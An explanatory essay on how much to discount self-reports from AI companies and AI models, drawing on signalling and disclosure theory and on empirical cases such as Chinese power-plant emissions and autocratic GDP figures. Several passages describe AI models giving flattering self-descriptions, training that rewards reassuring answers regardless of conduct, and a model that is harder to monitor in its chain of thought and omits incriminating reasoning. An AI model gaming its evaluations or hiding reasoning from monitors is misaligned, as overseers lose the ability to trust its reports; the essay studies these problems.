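# Discounting self-reports from AI companies and AI models that benefit from approval

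## The problem: reports from a party that wants approval

People who judge AI companies and AI models often have to start with what those companies and models say about themselves. A regulator reads a company's safety report, or a developer asks its own model how it would act in an untested situation. The company or model benefits from a favorable judgment, so the reader has to decide how much of the report to believe. This problem is older than AI. Pollsters face it when they ask people about drug use, as do shoppers when a manufacturer calls its product green.

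OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, is a typical company report. In it, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company also wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

The wording comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and a group of its own leaders oversees the process. Nearly the same words appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which covers the models before Astra. OpenAI cannot release such a model under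 its own rules without reaching this conclusion, so a reader who finds the phrase in a launch announcement learns little more than that OpenAI has decided to launch.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would ever deceive them, and it replies that it never would. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which states that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it interacts with. A model trained this way could give that reply because it had learned to be honest or because it had learned only the reply. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own conduct carry little information about the particular model speaking, and they advise against treating "I would not" as reassurance.

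The *evaluated party* is the company or model being judged, which benefits from a favourable verdict. The *evaluator* is whoever judges it, whether a regulator, a researcher, a customer, the public, or a developer testing its own model. A developer can be both at once, since it evaluates its model and then reports the result to a public that is evaluating the developer. A *self-report* is any statement by the evaluated party about its own conduct, dispositions or results. The *discount* is how much less a self-report changes the evaluator's belief than the same report from a disinterested source would. *Gaming* means improving the evidence without improving what it is meant to show, whether intentionally or as a result of training.

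### How much a reassurance is worth

The discount follows from a simple calculation. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 60% likely that a company's safeguards are adequate. The company then declares that they are. What matters is how often companies of each kind would make that declaration. Say that 98% of companies with adequate safeguards would, and 90% of companies with inadequate ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Dividing 98 by 90 gives the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is about 1.09. The evaluator updates by multiplying odds:

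$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A belief of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.09 gives about 1.63 to 1, or 62%, so the declaration raises the evaluator's belief by two percentage points.

Now suppose an outside laboratory runs a test that 90% of adequate companies and 30% of inadequate ones would pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds that the company is adequate from 1.5:1 to 4.5:1, and the probability from 60% to about 82%.

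| Evidence | Probability if adequate | Probability if inadequate | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company declares its safeguards adequate | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 62% |
| Company makes no such declaration | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | 23% |
| Company passes the outside test | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 82% |
| Company fails the outside test | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 18% |

If the laboratory had announced its result in the company's words, "these safeguards are adequate", the sentence would have moved the evaluator by 22 points instead of two. The discount is the 20-point difference. Discounting the company's declaration doesn't mean disbelieving it. The declaration is still true more often than not, because most companies in the example have adequate safeguards, and it still counts very slightly in the company's favour.

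Silence is much more informative than speech. About 95% of all companies in the example make the declaration, so an evaluator learns little from hearing it. Silence is five times as common among inadequate companies as among adequate ones, so it lowers the evaluator's belief that the company is adequate to 23%. This depends on the evaluator knowing that the company had an occasion to speak and that others in its position do. If companies often stay quiet for unrelated reasons, such as legal advice, silence becomes common among adequate and inadequate companies alike, and the ratio moves closer to one.

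An *admission against interest*, a report that makes the reporter look worse, can be informative for a similar reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one about the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI monitors this text for signs of misconduct and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor: it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A company whose new model was as easy to monitor as the old one would have almost no reason to report that it was harder, so the likelihood ratio is far from one and the evaluator can take the admission nearly at face value.

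The credit should apply only to the admission itself, though. A company may concede a small weakness to make its larger reassurances look candid, or disclose something it expects to leak anyway.

### Ignorance, bias and strategy

A self-report can be false because the evaluated party does not know the truth, leans towards a flattering answer without noticing, or knowingly misreports it. For example, a company might wrongly call its safeguards adequate because its tests missed a flaw, because staff who were keen to launch interpreted ambiguous results favourably, or because managers knew about the flaw and kept quiet. Outsiders would see the same claim in each case, but the cause is worth finding out because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

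The classic evidence that people can be ignorant of the reasons for their own choices comes from a psychology paper, Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

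Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about the causes of their behaviour apply a general theory of what usually causes what, rather than observing the causes by looking inward. Another of their experiments fits this well. Students read an upsetting scene from a John Updike novel, some with and some without a description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw it only afterwards predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it in the scene did no better than people who were guessing.

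Most of these experiments gave people no flattering answer to choose, so ignorance is the most likely explanation for the errors. But Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. They also concede that their studies do not show that people could never report such things accurately.

Anonymity doesn't improve a report when the reporter doesn't know a better answer, and a penalty can at most push a company to find out. The remedy is to measure the behaviour, as the researchers did with the stockings by counting people's choices.

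Psychologists study bias in self-reports mostly under the name of social desirability, the tendency to answer questions in a way that others will view favourably. They measure it with items such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which comes from a 1960 scale and appears in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Hardly anyone can truthfully agree with that, so a person who endorses many such statements is probably giving overly favourable answers elsewhere too. King (2022), in *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys*, notes that misreporting is pervasive and often extreme in fields where researchers can check answers against facts. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, found that the extent of misreporting depends on the survey's design and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing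 to report.

Language models show a similar bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models of that period shifted their answers to personality questionnaires towards desirable traits. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

Survey researchers have a way to separate deliberate human misreporting from the unintended kind. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, a review of survey methods in health research, distinguishes impression management, a conscious attempt to deceive, from self-deception, of which the respondent is unaware. Only impression management varies with whether answers are public or anonymous, so if answers change once nobody can trace them, the respondent was managing an impression. King's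 review suggests that a good deal of misreporting remains even when answers are anonymous, since signs of social desirability persist in anonymous surveys of sexual behaviour.

Removing the reporter from the question helps reduce unintended bias. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, instead of how "you" would behave, much of the favourable bias disappeared. A company can take a comparable step by setting the pass mark before anyone sees the test results.

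When misreporting is strategic, the remedy is to change what the reporter stands to gain. Survey researchers do this with list experiments. Half the respondents receive a list of harmless statements, the other half receive the same list plus one sensitive statement, and everyone reports only how many apply to them. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the sensitive statement applies to about 30% of people, and researchers learn this without any individual revealing whether it applies to them. Corstange (2008) writes in *Sensitive Questions, Truthful Answers* that the method can remove respondents' incentive to misrepresent themselves.

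Where direct questions had failed, Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, which gives respondents deniability, on language models, but it recovered nothing. This counts only somewhat against the idea that the models had accurate answers they would give under deniability, because models may not respond to deniability as people do. Blandfort and Pawar also say they could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

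A company cannot answer anonymously, so evaluators have to change its incentives by checking its claims or penalizing false ones. Formal models of the problem therefore distinguish cheap talk (a statement that takes no money or effort to make, that nobody can check, and that carries no penalty if false) from costly signals, which are acts that are easier for a party with the claimed quality than for one without it.

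### Gaming with and without intention

People write a company's reassurances and could have written something else, so it makes sense to ask what they intended. A model's reassurance may instead come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the grader scores "I would never deceive you" above "I might, under enough pressure". After enough rounds, the model will give the higher-scoring answer almost regardless of what it does when a task rewards deception, because the score never depended on that. This can happen even if the model doesn't want approval or have any view on the question. An honest model and a dishonest one become about equally likely to give the approved answer, so its likelihood ratio is near one.

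Anthropic aims to train Claude to act honestly as well as sound honest, and the training may well succeed at both, but a user cannot tell from an answer alone whether it did. Anthropic acknowledges that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude, and that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it.

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call it "gaming" when an AI system draws on human-written training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people a system is sentient, meaning able to feel (YFile, 2023). They stressed that gaming requires no intention to deceive. Birch's *Testing for Sentience in AI* (2024) describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that show human expressions of pain when pressed, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The designers don't intend to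 fool anyone, but a visitor who walked in without an explanation might still be horrified.

Birch also compares an AI system that has absorbed people's criteria for sentience to a company that knows what consumers accept as evidence of eco-friendliness and fakes it. He objects, in effect, that outward signs are evidence of sentience only if they are much more likely to appear with sentience than without it, and that gaming the criteria removes this difference.

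This is close to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The outside test in the worked example would have the same problem if companies with inadequate safeguards studied the test until 80% of them passed instead of 30%, without improving their safeguards. The likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.1, and a pass would raise the evaluator's belief from 60% to only 63%, barely more than the company's own word did. The share of all companies that pass would rise from 66% to 86%.

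## Formal models of when an interested report can be believed

The worked example above used an invented figure of 90% for the share of companies with inadequate safeguards that would call them adequate. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to derive such figures from what each side wants. They describe a game in which one party knows something and another has to act on what the first reports. Then they look for an equilibrium, which is a way of reporting and a way of interpreting reports such that neither party would gain by changing its own. How much the evaluator learns in equilibrium depends mostly on how far the two sides' interests differ, how much the reporting party would lose by making a false report, and whether anyone can check the report.

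### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a rational listener can learn from cheap talk. Suppose a company knows how safe its system is, on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely. A regulator decides how widely people may use the system and wants the decision to match the true value. The company wants the decision to be 0.05 higher than the true value. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wanted.

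The regulator can't rely on exact reports. If it believed them, a company at 0.50 would report 0.55. If the regulator noticed and subtracted 0.05, the company would respond by adding 0.10, and the adjustments would continue without end.

Vague reports can last. Suppose the company says only "poor", "fair" or "good", and the regulator responds to each word with the middle of the range that it covers. A company exactly on the border between two words must find them equally attractive, or companies just beside it would switch. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, restates the rule that follows for this example. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias $b$:

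$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

Here $t_j$ is the border between one word and the next. With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fill the scale exactly if the shortest is 0.133 long, which puts the borders at 0.133 and 0.467. A company at 0.467 would like a decision of 0.517. "Fair" gets it 0.300 and "good" gets it 0.733, both 0.217 away from what it wants. A fourth word won't fit, because the upper three ranges would have to exceed the shortest by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and those differences alone add up to more than 1.

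| Company's bias | Most words that can survive | Borders | Cut in the regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

These are upper limits. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the regulator ignores everything and the company therefore has no reason to choose its words carefully. (The original proof that the more informative equilibria exist contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

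The least flattering word is also the most precise. With a bias of 0.05, an evaluator who hears "poor" can place the true value within a range 0.133 long, compared with 0.533 for "good". This fits the earlier point that an evaluator can take an admission against interest nearly at face value.

The pattern can change if the company also decides what to find out. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who must spend resources to gather information before giving advice. In equilibrium, the sender reports everything it learns. In a version of the same numerical example, a sender who wants higher decisions can give *more* precise information when it recommends a high one. So a company that chooses its own safety tests could report every result candidly and still leave the regulator poorly informed about the bad cases, because it never looked closely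 at them.

A bias of 0.05 describes two parties who nearly agree, such as a supplier and a long-standing customer who both want a product that works. But a company applying for a licence usually wants it whatever the truth is. In this case, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker must be indifferent among all the messages it sends. If one statement made a licence more likely than another did, every applicant would make that statement. So when the decision is yes or no, all the statements that applicants actually make must lead to the same chance of a licence.

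An interested speaker can still report credibly on questions where it has no preference about the answer. A developer that earns the same from two models, and doesn't mind which one a customer picks, can credibly say which is safer, but not that either is safe enough.

### Verifiable disclosure

Now suppose the company can withhold a result but cannot fake it, as with a test result signed by an outside laboratory. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why such a company might disclose everything even if no law required it to.

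Imagine five companies with results of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Evaluators don't know which company has which result, so they value any silent company at the average of all the silent ones. If nobody discloses, that average is 50, and the companies with 70 and 90 gain by disclosing. The remaining three then average 30, so the company with 50 discloses too. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 also discloses. Evaluators now know that the only silent company has a result of 10. Economists call this *unravelling*.

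Partial disclosure fails for the same reason. A company that could prove a result of 70 wouldn't prove only "at least 40", so evaluators should assume that a company offering the weaker proof has a result of 40. Kartik likewise assumes in his analysis that the listener treats a claim covering a range as if its lowest value were true.

In practice many companies stay silent and suffer little for it. One explanation, which Robert Verrecchia gave in 1983, is that disclosure can be expensive. Suppose it takes 15 points off each of the five companies' payoffs, perhaps because the result also reveals a trade secret. The company on 50 still discloses, because it keeps 35, while staying silent would put it in a group that averages 30. The company on 30 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 15 and silence is worth 20. Unravelling stops there, and evaluators can't tell the company on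 10 from the company on 30.

Ronald Dye proposed in 1985 that some companies can benefit from silence because evaluators may not know whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose there are five more companies, with the same spread of true quality as the first five, that never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. If the companies that scored 10 and 30 stay silent, they join a group of seven whose average quality is about 41. Both are better off being judged by that average than by their own scores, while the company that scored 50 is better off disclosing.

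This is probably the exception that matters most for AI companies. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run on a model before release, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and appear to have no result. If a rule required every developer to run a particular test, a silent developer could no longer plausibly claim to have no result, even if the rule let developers keep their results private.

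Evaluators may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and these predictions explained much of how much they hid. In the five-company example, if evaluators valued every silent company at 40, the companies on 10 and 30 would both gain by hiding, and evaluators would overrate the pair by 20 points on average. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

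Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, an extra sender or better outside information can leave an evaluator worse off. If a company is better than the evaluator would infer from its silence, it expects other sources to correct that low opinion at least in part, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure itself. When concealing or falsifying information costs money instead, the effect can reverse, and each sender's openness encourages the others to be open.

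Little of what AI companies publish counts as verifiable disclosure. A number in a developer's safety report is verifiable only if outsiders can rerun the test or the developer could not practically have made the number up. Otherwise it is closer to a statement that the developer could fake at some risk.

### Penalties for false reports

Kartik studied that middle ground by adding to the cheap-talk game a cost of lying that grows with the square of the distance between the claim and the truth. The cost might come from the chance of an audit and a fine, the effort of doctoring records, or a dislike of lying. Suppose the company's bias is 0.5, which would make cheap talk uninformative, and the cost has a strength of 1. Solving Kartik's equations for these values shows that companies below about 0.39 now reveal their true position, though almost all of them exaggerate. A company at 0.20 claims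 about 0.52, and the regulator, who knows the usual degree of exaggeration, converts 0.52 back into 0.20. If the company reported its true 0.20, the regulator would take it for a company at about 0.04. Above about 0.39, every company claims the maximum, and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

A regulator can apply the right discount to companies in general and still treat an unusually scrupulous one unfairly. When penalties are weaker, more companies claim the maximum, and in this example the reports become worthless once the bias exceeds the strength of the penalty by 0.25. When penalties are very strong, the reports approach the truth. Kartik shows that if companies may also stay silent, then as penalties grow stronger the outcome approaches the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

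Stronger penalties for misreporting can make testing less informative. Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, analysed an organisation in which one person runs an experiment and can misreport the result at a cost, while a superior can audit the report. They found that encouraging informative experiments often conflicts with discouraging misreporting. This is a reason for a regulator of AI companies to set the tests as well as the fines.

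### Costly signals

A company can also show that it is careful by doing something expensive, which Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling says is informative when a careless company wouldn't find it worthwhile. Suppose approval is worth 10 to any company, and the evaluator approves only companies that delay a launch for extra checks. The delay costs a careful company 6, because it would have done most of the checks anyway. It costs a careless company 14, because the checks turn up problems that it then has to fix. The careful company gains 4 by delaying, while the careless one would lose 4 and so launches without approval, which lets the evaluator tell them apart.

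Approval has to be worth more than the signal costs the careful company and less than it costs the careless one:

$$\text{cost if careful} < \text{value of approval} < \text{cost if careless}$$

If delaying costs both companies the same amount, the evaluator learns nothing from whether they delay, however large the cost. Both delay if it costs 6, and neither does if it costs 14. So an evaluator who hears that a safety measure cost a company a billion dollars still needs to know what it would have cost a company that cared less about safety.

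The delay needed also depends on how much approval is worth. If approval were worth 20 instead of 10, the careless company would pay the 14 too, so the evaluator would need a longer delay to separate the companies. If the original delay lasted six weeks and costs rise steadily with time, each week costs the careful company 1 and the careless one about 2.3. With approval worth 10, four weeks is too short, since the careless company would pay 9.3 and still gain. Any delay from about four and a half weeks up to ten weeks separates the companies, and the shorter ones waste less of the careful company's money.

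A signal that costs every company the same can work if companies value approval differently. A careful company might expect to keep its approval for years and value it at 10, while a careless one expects an accident to end it soon and values it at 5. If the signal costs 6, only the careful company gains by paying for it. Economists call such a cost "burned money" because it need not buy anything. In a footnote, Kartik cites David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks's result that a sender in the cheap-talk game who can burn enough money can reveal its information completely. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) proves that as the amount available to burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk. A company therefore gains little by burning a token amount.

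Real signals seldom separate companies perfectly. Suppose all careful companies delay a launch, and so do 20% of careless ones, because their products aren't ready. The likelihood ratio is 5, and a delay raises an evaluator's belief that a company is careful from 60% to 88%. If half the careless companies had unfinished products, the ratio would be 2 and the belief would rise only to 75%. When a company presents a delay as a sign of caution, an evaluator therefore first needs to know whether it could have launched on time.

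Companies that misjudge themselves create a further difficulty. A careless company that believes it is careful delays because it expects the delay to cost 6, and later discovers that it costs 14. Spence's condition therefore has to hold for the costs that companies expect when they decide. The evaluator might still learn something by watching what happens during the delay.

### Measures that the evaluated party can game

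Evaluators often rely on a score, such as a benchmark result or a safety rating. The evaluated party can't simply choose its score, but it can push the score up. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, studied parties that differ in two ways: in what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how easily they can improve on it for show. In a simple version,

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{stakes} \times \text{gaming ability}$$

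Gaming ability covers skill, money and willingness to cheat. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1, so that parties differ as much in one as in the other. An evaluator who sees a score above the average should credit the party with only part of the difference. The best fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality:

$$\text{weight on the score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{stakes}^2}$$

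At stakes of 0.5 the weight is 0.8, so a party that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1.6 points better than average. At stakes of 2 the weight is 0.2, so a party with the same score is probably about 0.4 points better. If there were no gaming, the evaluator would credit the party with the full 2 points, so the discount is 20% at the lower stakes and 80% at the higher.

Evaluators have to discount scores because companies game them to different degrees. If every company inflated its score by 10 points, the evaluator could subtract 10 and lose no information. Scores are misleading when some companies inflate them by 2 points and others by 18, and outsiders don't know which companies did which. If companies agreed on a common way of preparing for a test, the results could become more informative even if the companies gamed it just as much.

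The best weight to put on a score also depends on whether good companies are better or worse at gaming it. Among students, good schooling and expensive test preparation tend to go together, so a high score remains fairly good evidence of ability. But online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which would make a high rating weaker evidence of quality. At stakes of 2, a correlation of 0.6 between quality and gaming ability raises the best weight from 0.2 to about 0.3. A correlation of −0.6 makes the weight slightly negative, so a high score becomes weak evidence of low quality.

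As stakes rise, a score becomes a weaker measure of quality and a stronger measure of gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing the same behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for those who were already watching. This could happen with a developer's internal safety test. Once the marketing department starts to advertise the score, the engineers may no longer learn much from it.

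So far the stakes have been fixed, but an evaluator who relies on a score helps to set them. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model gaming as proportional to the weight the evaluator puts on the score. Suppose the evaluator begins with ungamed scores and gives them a weight of 1. Companies respond by gaming, which lowers the best weight to 0.5. When the evaluator cuts the weight to 0.5, companies game less, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The adjustments get smaller until the weight settles at about 0.68, which is the best weight for the amount of gaming it causes.

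An evaluator can do better than that by giving the report less weight. The last column below is the average squared error in judging quality, calculated from Frankel and Kartik's formula.

| Weight the evaluator announces | Best weight once companies have responded | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (take the score at face value) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

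Taking a gameable score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. Error is lowest when the evaluator gives the score a weight of 0.59. At about 0.68, the weight is already the best one for the existing scores, so lowering it slightly hardly worsens the evaluator's use of them. But lowering it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the scores themselves better.

The lower weight is hard to stick to, because once the scores are in, the evaluator can see that a weight of 0.74 would be more accurate. If companies expect the evaluator to switch to 0.74, they will game the scores more from the start. A regulator could commit to the lower weight by writing it into a published rule. Customers who compare AI models on a public leaderboard can't do the same, because one customer's restraint has almost no effect on how much developers game. Frankel and Kartik make this point about colleges, which each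 use test scores in the way that suits them best and together make the scores less accurate.

Frankel and Kartik's advice reverses in some cases. The evaluator may want to put more weight on the score if the effort that raises it also does some good, as when a company prepares for a safety test by fixing real faults, or if the evaluator cares mainly about gaming ability. When there are several measures, they suggest cutting the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. In credit scoring, for example, the length of a borrower's credit history might deserve relatively more weight than how much of the current credit limit the borrower is using.

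Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that making a test somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when scores determine prices, such as wages or loan terms. This happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores, because the improvement restores the market's trust in the scores faster than it reduces opportunities to game. It never happens when scores only decide who gets a fixed number of places.

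### When training does the optimising

The speaker in these games weighs what they would gain or lose from each statement, and company managers plausibly do something similar. Reinforcement learning does much of this weighing for a language model, with the grader's scoring rule in place of the speaker's preferences.

If a grader rewards a model for reassuring answers regardless of how the model behaves elsewhere, the model has the same incentive as the company that wants a licence whatever the truth is. The model's bias would be close to the mild 0.05 only if the grader knew how the model actually behaves and rewarded it mostly for describing that behaviour correctly.

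A regulator learns to discount exaggeration, but a grader with a fixed scoring rule doesn't. Kartik considers listeners who sometimes take claims at face value. A speaker with a large enough bias would always make the highest possible claim to such a listener. A grader that cannot check the model's answers is this kind of listener throughout training, so the user who later reads the answers has to do all the discounting.

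The cheap-talk game also assumes that the speaker knows the truth, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a model may have little information about its own dispositions.

Disclosure and costly signals apply less well to AI models. A model has no signed test result to reveal or hide, and its developer decides what outsiders may examine. A badly behaved model can usually write that it would never deceive anyone as easily as a well-behaved one can. A model's conduct would work as a costly signal only if the model gave up something that a badly behaved model would miss more, and evaluators rarely know what that would be.

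The theory of manipulable measures fits language models best. Frankel and Kartik note that their formula can be treated as a direct assumption about behaviour, so it can apply even if nobody intends to game the measure. For a language model, the stakes are how hard training pushes on the score or on things that resemble it, and gaming ability is how far training can raise the score without changing the underlying disposition. These values are harder to estimate for AI models than for colleges or websites, which an evaluator can study by the thousands. Someone judging a new AI model may have only a few comparable models and has to guess how much their gaming ability varies.

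A developer testing its own model can keep a test out of training, which leaves the stakes near zero, and then give the result nearly full weight. A regulator can rarely do this. Companies game a score because they expect someone to act on it, so a regulator can't use the score without encouraging them to game it. In training, a score affects the model only if the developer feeds it back in. The approach stops working if a model fails and the developer keeps adjusting the training until a version passes, because the score has then shaped the model.

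## Company reports compared with independent measurements

The formal models don't show how much to discount any real report. To estimate that, researchers need a second record of the same facts, outside the reporting party's control. They have found such records for power plants, national economies and corporate promises. The gaps between the reports and these records range from almost nothing to an entire reported improvement.

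### Pollution reports and satellite readings

On 1 July 2014, China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power plants. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas for most plants, and to 50 for those in "key regions", the crowded and heavily polluted areas around cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. Monitors in the chimneys recorded the concentration every hour, and the operators uploaded the readings to public websites.

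Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. They had chimney data for 256 plants in four provinces. Because a satellite picks up all the sulphur dioxide over an area, they limited the comparison to 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They then estimated how much each measure changed after the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather and differences between plants.

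| Where the plants were | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in the plants' own readings | Change in the satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 | −33 | −21 |
| Key regions | 50 | −51 | 0 |

The changes are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. A fall of 51 log points is a fall of about 40%.

In the less polluted regions, the operators' reports agree well with the satellite measurements. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, to reduce interference from neighbouring plants, both the reports and the satellite data showed a fall of about 27 points. Although these operators wanted to look compliant, on average they seem to have reported accurately.

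Satellite measurements showed no improvement in the key regions. If they had picked up the same share of the reported fall as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a drop of about 33 points, but the largest drop within the margin of error is about 19. The small number of plants weakens this result. Key regions supplied about a fifth of the monthly observations, which suggests only about seven plants.

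The operators may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. They may also have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors, in which case every published reading could have been true. That would still be gaming, because the readings would have improved without the air getting cleaner. Karplus and colleagues looked for signs that other factories nearby had begun to pollute more and found none. They also studied periods, averaging 19 days, when a plant reported that its pollution controls weren't working properly and its data went missing. After the deadline, plants in the key regions reported much better compliance once the data came back, while there was little change elsewhere.

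The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so an operator who couldn't meet the limit had little to lose by faking a reading. This is the weak-penalty case in Kartik's model. Even so, plants in the key regions reported exceeding the new limit about half the time in the period after the deadline. An evaluator can believe those reports almost completely, which makes it unlikely that every operator was cheating.

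### Estimating a discount from night-time light

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite data to estimate how much to discount governments' own reports of economic growth. An authoritarian government may be able to publish a flattering figure without any statistician, journalist or opposition party contradicting it. But economic activity produces light at night, which satellites record and governments can't easily fake. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and include ratings of each country's political freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation.

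Light is a crude measure of an economy, so Martinez didn't try to read growth directly off the satellite images. The regression instead estimates how much reported GDP tends to rise when a country gets 1% brighter, and lets that number vary with how authoritarian the country is. Democracies serve as the baseline. If light follows real activity in the same way everywhere, then any extra GDP that autocracies report for the same increase in light is exaggeration:

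$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\text{reported growth per unit of light in autocracies}}{\text{reported growth per unit of light in democracies}} - 1$$

Suppose that democracies report 3% more GDP when their lights at night get 10% brighter, and autocracies report 4.05% more. These figures are invented, but their ratio matches Martinez's result. Since 4.05 is 1.35 times 3, autocracies overstate their growth by 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of a true growth rate of 2% being reported as 2.7%.

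An evaluator can correct for this by dividing an autocracy's reported growth by 1.35, which lowers it by about 26%. If an economy grew by 2% a year but reported 2.7%, then over the 21 years between the first and last years of the data it would grow by 52% but appear to have grown by 75%.

The method could mistake real growth for exaggeration if light does not follow economic activity in the same way everywhere. For example, an autocracy that grows by pumping more oil could add a lot to its GDP and very little to its light. Differences in electrification, the growth of cities or the competence of statistical offices could have similar effects. In an earlier version of the study, Martinez reports that none of these factors explains the gap.

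The timing of the gap is better evidence, I think most readers would agree, than any list of controls.

The gap widens in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at all of these times, whereas an upcoming election does little to change a country's oil wells or power lines.

The exaggeration is also concentrated in the parts of GDP that outsiders can't check. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez explained that autocracies don't inflate checkable figures such as international trade, where one country's exports appear in another country's import records. They mostly inflate public investment and government spending, which have no such second record. Since the 35% is an average across all of GDP, those two categories need a much larger discount, while the trade figures need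 none.

The method measures exaggeration by autocracies only relative to democracies, so if democratic governments also exaggerate a little, the true figure is higher than 35%. The correction is also too crude to use for a single country in a single year. For example, applying it mechanically to a recession would imply that autocracies exaggerate their own slumps.

### Profits just above zero

Sometimes researchers have no outside measurement and can only look for patterns in the reports themselves. A well-known example is Burgstahler and Dichev's *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), which examined the annual profits of American companies from 1976 to 1994. If companies didn't particularly care about avoiding a loss, the number of companies at each level of profit should change smoothly around zero. Burgstahler and Dichev found too few companies with small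 losses and too many with small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would have had a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit.

A company can do this by booking a sale early or by assuming that more of its customers will pay their bills. It can also postpone maintenance or research, which leaves the reported profit true but less informative about how the business is doing. The chart can't show which of these methods companies used. It also can't show which companies used them, since many of those with small profits earned them in the ordinary way.

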